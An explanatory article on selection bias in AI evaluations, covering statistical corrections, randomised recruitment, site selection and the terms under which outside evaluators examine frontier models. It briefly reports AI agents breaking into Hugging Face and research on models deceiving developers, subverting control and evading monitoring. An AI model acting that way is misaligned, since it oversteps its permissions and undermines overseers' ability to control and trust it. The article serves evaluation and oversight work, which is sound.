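The same formula works for the effect of a tool. The 200 caseworkers in the council's analysis saved 10 minutes a letter. If the chatbot is worth its price at an average saving of 3 minutes, the tipping point is (3 − 0.2 × 10) / 0.8, or 1.25 minutes. The council should buy it for everyone unless the other 800 would save less than that. Team leaders could probably say whether such a small saving is likely, even if they couldn't estimate the average. The council should set the 3-minute threshold before the pilot, because someone who already knows the result can choose a threshold that makes it look robust.

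### Lee's bounds for unequal dropout

Worst-case bounds require an outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value. A satisfaction rate has both, 0% and 100%, but a programming task can take almost any length of time. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method that doesn't require these limits for randomised trials where one arm is missing more results than the other.

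METR saw such a difference in its second trial, where some developers abandoned tasks when they could not use AI. Suppose a trial assigns 100 tasks to each arm. Developers finish 90 with AI and 72 without it. The tasks they finish without AI take 4 hours on average. With AI, 18 tasks take 1 hour, 54 take 3 hours and 18 take 8 hours, an average of 3.6. (These numbers are invented.)

Lee's method assumes that the treatment affects missing results in only one direction. Here, withholding AI may cause developers to abandon a task but never causes them to finish one they would otherwise have abandoned. Random assignment makes the two sets of tasks alike, so developers would have finished about 72 of the 90 tasks without AI as well. They finished the other 18 only because they had AI. The share to remove from the AI arm is:

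(0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 20%

Nobody knows which 18 tasks these are, so the researchers try the two extremes.

| Tasks removed from the AI arm | Average time with AI | Change from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 hours | −10% |
| The 18 longest | 2.5 hours | −38% |
| The 18 shortest | 4.25 hours | +6% |

AI therefore changed the time taken by between −38% and +6% on tasks that developers would finish with or without it. The bounds don't cover the abandoned tasks, which may be the ones where AI helps most. They also don't correct for tasks developers never submitted, because those are missing from both arms.

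Lee used the method to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could compare hourly wages only among people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Four years after random assignment, 61% of those offered the programme were earning a wage, compared with 57% of the others. Lee removed 6.8% of the wages in the first group and found an effect on wages between −1.9% and +9.3%. Filling in the missing wages with extreme values gave a range from −75% to +80%.

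When both arms lose about the same share of results, the bounds are close together. At week 90 of the Job Corps study, when employment was nearly equal, they were 4.2% and 4.3%. But these narrow bounds can be trusted only if the one-direction assumption holds. If some developers abandon tasks because they have no AI, and others because AI has made a mess of the code, the two arms could lose equal numbers of tasks but be left with different kinds. Lee suggests comparing the background characteristics of the cases that remain. A clear difference would count against the assumption, but finding none doesn't prove it.

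Background information can also narrow the bounds. Lee divided people into five groups by the wage predicted from their characteristics, calculated bounds within each group and averaged them, which narrowed the range by about 11%. Researchers in an AI trial could similarly group tasks by how long developers expected them to take.

The bounds become harder to interpret if the treatment changes what people do as well as how well they do it. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds With Multilayered Sample Selection* (Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal, 2024) shows that when training moves workers to different employers, Lee's bounds combine the effect of training on wages with the difference in pay between employers. If developers with AI took on a more ambitious version of each task, bounds on their time would combine the effect of AI on their speed with the effect of the larger task.

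### Heckman's selection model

Bounds give a range. The economist James Heckman's selection model gives a single figure, at the price of stronger assumptions. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to women's work and wages. For the council's pilot, the model would have two equations:

trust = effect of recorded traits + unrecorded influences on trust

willingness to join = effect of recorded traits + effect of payment + unrecorded influences on joining

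A caseworker joins the trial if her willingness is above zero, and the council sees her trust in the chatbot only if she joins. Enthusiasm for AI is unrecorded and raises both willingness and trust, so people who join tend to trust the chatbot more than their recorded traits would predict.

The model treats this excess as a term missing from the first equation. If the unrecorded influences follow bell curves, and leaving recorded traits aside for simplicity:

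participants' average = population average + *c* × λ

Here *c* measures how strongly the unrecorded influences on joining vary with those on trust, and λ depends only on the share of people who join.

| Share who join | λ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 |
| 20% | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0 |

The council can't solve this equation with a single participation rate. If 20% join and their average trust is 7, the population average could be 7 if *c* is 0, or 4.2 if *c* is 2. The council needs something that changes how many people join without changing how much they trust the chatbot.

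A randomly assigned payment could do this. Suppose 20% of the staff offered nothing join and average 7, while 50% of those offered £100 join and average 6. The 1-point difference comes from λ falling from 1.40 to 0.80, so *c* is 1 / (1.40 − 0.80), or about 1.67. The population average is then 7 − 1.67 × 1.40, or about 4.7.

When the model includes recorded traits, researchers first estimate each person's chance of joining, then add the matching λ to the equation for trust. Without a variable like the payment, they can still do the calculation if λ varies with those traits, but the result depends heavily on the assumed normal distributions.

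Suitable variables are rare in ordinary data. Whether a manager forwarded the invitation would affect who joined, but managers who like AI may also influence what their staff think of it. Lee rejected the usual selection models for Job Corps for this reason, because education, criminal record and the other characteristics that predicted employment could also affect wages. In *Accounting for Non-Response Bias using Participation Incentives and Survey Design*, McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen use participation incentives as the variable in a study of HIV testing, with a version of the model that doesn't need the bell-curve assumption.

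### Randomised payments and reminders

Researchers could check such corrections against the truth in a Norwegian survey. The national statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the COVID-19 lockdown of March 2020, and randomly varied the financial incentive for taking part. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked the survey to government records, which showed how people who never answered had fared at work.

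Participants' employment and earnings differed substantially from those of non-participants, and adjusting for many recorded characteristics did little to reduce the difference. According to a summary by BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, some common weighting methods made the bias worse. Higher incentives raised participation but also increased the bias.

The researchers could also detect the bias without the government records, because average answers differed between groups offered different incentives. Random assignment makes these groups alike, so their average answers should match if participation is unrelated to the answers.

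Dutz and colleagues then tried existing methods of correcting for unrecorded differences, which gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the true figures. This seems to be partly because people stay out of surveys for different reasons. Money can persuade some who saw the invitation and declined, while reminders can reach those who never noticed it. In Norway, incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions.

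This can mislead. In a hypothetical company, 1,000 staff rate their trust in a chatbot from 0 to 10, and the true average is 5.4.

| Staff | Number | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Join at the first invitation, unpaid | 300 | 7 |
| Join only if paid | 100 | 8 |
| Join only after a reminder | 100 | 5 |
| Never join | 500 | 4 |

The first invitation alone gives an average trust rating of 7.0. Adding payment raises participation from 30% to 40% but moves the average to 7.25, further from the true average. A reminder raises participation by the same amount and lowers the average to 6.5. If the employer looked only at payment, it would conclude that reluctant people trust the chatbot more and guess that the 500 who never join trust it even more. Using a model with a single scale of willingness, like Heckman's, leads to the same mistake.

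Dutz and colleagues built a model that separates people who decline from people who don't notice. Its estimates were narrower and closer to the truth than the other methods' estimates. That is encouraging, but they developed the model after seeing how the other methods had failed on the same data, so it still needs testing on other surveys.

An AI pilot could copy the design. Before announcing it, the council could randomly divide the staff into groups offered nothing, £50 or £150 for completing the pilot, and send reminders to a random half of each group. It would then assign participants to the chatbot or to writing by hand, as before, and compare trust and time saved across the payment groups.

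Suppose 20% of the unpaid group join and the chatbot saves them 10 minutes a letter, while 40% of the £150 group join and save 7. If everyone who would join unpaid would also join for £150, the people whom the money brought in save:

(0.4 × 7 − 0.2 × 10) / 0.2 = 4 minutes

The council would then have good reason to doubt that the remaining staff would save 10 minutes. It should pay participants for completing the pilot, not for good results, so that the money affects who joins but not how they work.

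The main obstacle is sample size. If the invented employer offered payment to a random half of its staff and sent no reminders, it would have about 150 unpaid and 200 paid participants. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 2 points), the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 0.4 points, so the employer would probably fail to detect the true gap of 0.25. A chatbot company with millions of users would not have this problem.

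BFI points out that randomising incentives need not cost more, because researchers can distribute the same budget at random. But colleagues may resent being paid different amounts for the same work. NatCen (2020) reports widespread concern among British ethics committees, survey sponsors and researchers that unequal incentives violate expectations of fairness. Randomising only the reminders would avoid that objection, but it would provide no information about people who saw the invitation and declined.

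### Comparing ways to recruit

Researchers can also try to leave fewer people out in the first place. Each design below addresses a different part of the problem.

| Design | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random invitation with high pay | Reaches people with little time or interest | Expensive, and many still refuse |
| Random allocation of licences | Enthusiasm no longer decides who gets the tool | Some licences go unused, and people can ignore surveys |
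| Opt-out enrolment | Includes people who would never return a form | Consent is weaker, and reluctant people may barely use the tool |
| Randomising whole teams | Includes keen and reluctant staff | Needs many teams, and individuals have less choice |
| Following up a random sample of people who didn't respond | Measures some of the missing people directly | Takes persistence, and some remain out of reach |

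Payments for taking part have to be very large to work well. BFI's *What Drives (Gaps In) Scientific Study Participation* (2023) describes a study in which researchers asked randomly chosen Chicago households to mail in a blood sample for a COVID-19 antibody test. They randomly offered households nothing, $100 or $500, and 6%, 17% and 29% took part, respectively. Without payment, 2% of households in poorer areas took part, compared with 10% in better-off ones. The $100 payment widened this gap, and only $500 closed it. Even at $500, 71% of households did not take part, so worst-case bounds would still be 71 percentage points wide.

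Random allocation of licences is better suited to an employer, which can check usage records to see how typical staff treat a tool they didn't ask for. If the employer also randomly chooses who goes without the tool, it can estimate the effect of offering it. Unlike a preference trial, this design can't measure how much having a choice matters. It also doesn't ensure that people answer questions. At the Department for Business and Trade, only about 18% of randomly chosen licence holders returned a diary.

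Opt-out enrolment would help most when participants have to do almost nothing, such as let their employer analyse existing records. It would help less when they have to use a new tool for eight weeks, because that takes effort, as did the clinic visit that half of the English angina patients never made even under the opt-out procedure.

Randomising whole teams answers the question of what happens if the employer introduces the tool for everyone. It also stops colleagues at neighbouring desks from sharing it across the two arms. The disadvantage is that people in the same team tend to be alike, so each extra person adds less information:

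effective number of people = number of people / (1 + (team size − 1) × similarity within teams)

With 50 teams of 20 and a similarity between teammates of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 1,000 staff provide as much information as about 510 independent people. With only a handful of teams, researchers could easily mistake the effect of one good manager for the effect of AI.

Following up a random sample of people who didn't respond probably gives a survey the best value for money. Suppose the Department for Business and Trade had randomly chosen 100 of the roughly 680 licence holders whose diaries were missing, and telephoned them until 80 answered. If 40 of the 80 were satisfied, only 20 of the 100 answers would still be unknown, and the worst-case range for all licence holders would shrink from 23%–91% to about 50%–64%. Because the sample is small, chance could move each end by about 7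 points, but the range would still be far narrower.

*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses a cheaper method, which extrapolates the difference between early and late respondents to people who never respond. The method needs no randomisation, but the Norwegian results are a reason not to assume that reluctance follows a single pattern.

In a trial of a tool, the follow-up must do more than ask questions, because people who never used the chatbot can't report how much time it saved them. The council could offer a random sample of them a well-paid day using it, and randomly assign which letters they write with the chatbot and which by hand. One day is too short to show how they would use it after two months, but it would give the council some direct evidence about people who are otherwise missing from the trial.

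Researchers should not keep calling someone who has clearly refused. That rule may exclude few people when they are only asked to return a form, since outright refusals were rare in the Dutch tissue trial.

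## Developers and sites that choose to be tested

Organisations also choose whether to take part in tests. A hospital can decline to pilot an AI tool, and an AI company can refuse to let outsiders examine its models. Organisations that agree often have a say in what the researchers see and publish, which individual volunteers rarely have.

### The first sites to join

Site-selection bias can occur when a programme's effect at a site is related to whether that site adopts or tests it. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this bias using 111 randomised trials of the same programme, covering 8.6 million US households. The company Opower ran the programme with electricity utilities, which sent customers information meant to persuade them to save energy. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict savings at the next 101 sites, but the predictions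 were substantially too high.

Utilities in areas with more environmentalists were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Utilities also began with customers who used a lot of energy, so the average saving fell when they extended the programme to others.

The same thing could happen with an AI tool that takes notes for doctors. Suppose it saves 30 minutes a day at the first ten hospitals to try it and would save 15 at another 101. The average across all 111 is:

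(10 × 30 + 101 × 15) / 111 ≈ 16 minutes

Someone with data from only the first ten would predict almost twice that. If the ten results were similar, the prediction would also look precise, and adding more doctors at the same hospitals would not correct it. The saving could shrink within each hospital too. If the pilot covered the 20% of doctors with the most paperwork, and the others would save only 10 minutes, the hospital's average would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

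Allcott warns that predictions can remain biased even after many replications. Researchers can adjust for measured differences between sites, but according to a World Bank blog post on the study, a site may succeed because of things that are hard to measure, such as close social networks.

Little direct evidence shows whether schools and hospitals that pilot AI follow this pattern, and related evidence from schools points the other way. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) calculated what a study of Reading First, a US reading programme, would have found in only the school districts that had participated in 11 earlier studies. On average, the estimated effect would have been 0.10 standard deviations lower than in the wider population. Districts that agree to host research may already have good teaching,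 which would leave a new programme less to improve.

The closest evidence for hospitals concerns software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used model at the University of Michigan's hospital. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first patient a higher risk score 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the developer had reported between 76% and 83%. The developer's hospitals may have suited the model better, but the researchers also defined sepsis differently, so site selection is only one possible explanation for the gap.

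A health service could avoid relying on early adopters by listing every hospital that might eventually use a tool and inviting a random sample of them to pilot it. Some would decline, but the service would know which ones and could compare their size, staffing and computer systems with those of the hospitals that accepted.

### Which developers and models outsiders examine

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a single refusal can leave out a large part of the target population. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them, then approved the parts of that information that METR could publish.

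A company with weak safeguards has a reason to stay out of voluntary testing, and its absence would make the industry look safer than it is. But the companies that take part could also be the ones with the most capable models, and so the greatest risks, which would bias the results the other way. The direction of the overall bias depends on which effect is larger.

A company that agrees to a test also influences which models outsiders see. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models, which it describes as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, external tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have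 been using earlier versions internally for months. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture.

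OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has published its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and so has Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | What it can disclose about the limits |
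|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with internal tools | Anthropic can redact information in set categories | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on four questions about models subverting control | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
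| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the one its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but argues that it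 does not meet Altman's commitment.

The rules about which employees Apollo can talk to could cause selection bias. OpenAI approves in advance the people Apollo's team can talk to freely, though the team can ask to speak to more. If other employees approach the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might deter someone who wants to report a problem. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so information that OpenAI is reluctant to confirm is the most likely to be missing. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

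The restriction on internal-only models is more serious for Transluce's public report because the newest models may be the riskiest. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers will know more than the public.

Companies also choose their evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back. Goodfire's role is less independent, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

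### Evidence that readers cannot see

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much private evidence can matter. The three METR researchers read Anthropic's internal report on whether its models might act against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

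Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. A veto can still bias what the public knows if companies sometimes use it. Suppose evaluators write six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and companies block two of the critical ones. Six of the eight published reviews, or 75%, are then favourable, compared with 60% of those written. Evaluators might also soften a review to get it published. Jurkovic and colleagues report making only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and none to their conclusions.

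Redaction can be extensive even when the company has no veto over the findings. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to judge how much AI was accelerating the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

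METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so the redactions do not necessarily hide bad news. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

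Even a small difference in wording between the public and private versions of a report can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

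After seeing the private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Other scientists could then judge whether an investigation was competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Companies have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep training details secret, because those details could help a competitor build a more dangerous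 model. But an evaluator could safely publish the number of requests a company refused.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also bias results by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, which let developers test models privately before release. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

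Suppose all the versions are equally good, but chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The more versions a developer tests, the further the best score will be above the true one:

| Versions tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | +8 points |
| 10 | +15 points |
| 27 | +20 points |

A developer that tested 27 versions would appear to be about 20 points ahead of a rival that tested only one, even if their models were equally good.

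The site's operators disputed several of the paper's claims. They replied that versions differ in quality, so the one with the best score is probably better than the others, and that a developer who submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. The first point is correct but only partly answers the criticism, because the version with the best score still tends to be lucky as well as good. The operators could remove the effect of luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones.

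New votes would not help if the developer released a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025 Meta promoted a high ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted to please human voters. The public version ranked far lower. The operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they updated their rules to prevent similar confusion.

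### Reporting who took part

Medicine has a standard way to show who is missing from a trial. Under the CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals require, researchers should include a diagram that follows participants through the study. It shows how many people were assessed for eligibility, how many were excluded and why, and how many were assigned to each treatment, lost from each group and analysed.

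A developer can publish a system card without such a diagram. One would have helped with Anthropic's bug bounty, in which only 183 of the 405 people invited counted as active. It would show how many of the other 222 declined, how many accepted but never started, and how many tried briefly and stopped. If most never started, the result depends on a smaller group than the 405 invited, but the system's strength did not drive the others away. If many skilled people stopped after an hour because they were getting nowhere, that is some evidence that the system was hard to break.

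Missing answers matter in staff surveys too, especially small ones. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer to a survey question as a "no". If a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 say no while one doesn't answer, the share who think it could is either 0% or about 6%. Reporting 16 noes hides the possibility that one person had seen something the others hadn't.

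METR also criticised the survey's size, framing and answer options. It judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

The CONSORT diagram counts the people who are missing but doesn't show how they would have answered. It usually begins with people the researchers assessed, so it leaves out those who never heard of the trial. It also isn't designed for tests of companies, where the missing data are mostly models and documents. For those tests, Transluce's promise to list which requests OpenAI approved and declined is closer to what readers need.

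### When testing is compulsory

Compulsory testing prevents developers from staying out by choice. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require access to a model, including its source code, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

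Neither law guarantees an unbiased picture. The EU rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A company also knows its own records far better than an inspector does, and can answer each question accurately without volunteering information the inspector didn't ask for. If a developer can choose its auditor, it may prefer a lenient one.

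Voluntary access can arguably go deeper than access required by a regulator. An employee may speak more openly to a METR researcher at the next desk than to an official who can fine the company, and a company facing a fine will probably have its lawyers check every answer. Cooperation can also grow. For example, Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

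Another reason not to rely on audits yet, according to Cotra, is that companies' claims about whether they could lose control of their models are too imprecise for an auditor to verify. She thinks investigators should first produce much more evidence, which could support shared standards for regulators to enforce.

But a company can end voluntary access whenever it wants, and the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's programme shows how quickly a company can narrow the terms. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The access is similar, but banks can't refuse examiners.

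The two approaches can work together. A law can set a minimum for every developer, including those that would never invite an evaluator in, while willing companies offer more. Lawmakers could also require every evaluator to publish a list of what it asked to see and what the company refused, as Transluce has promised to do.
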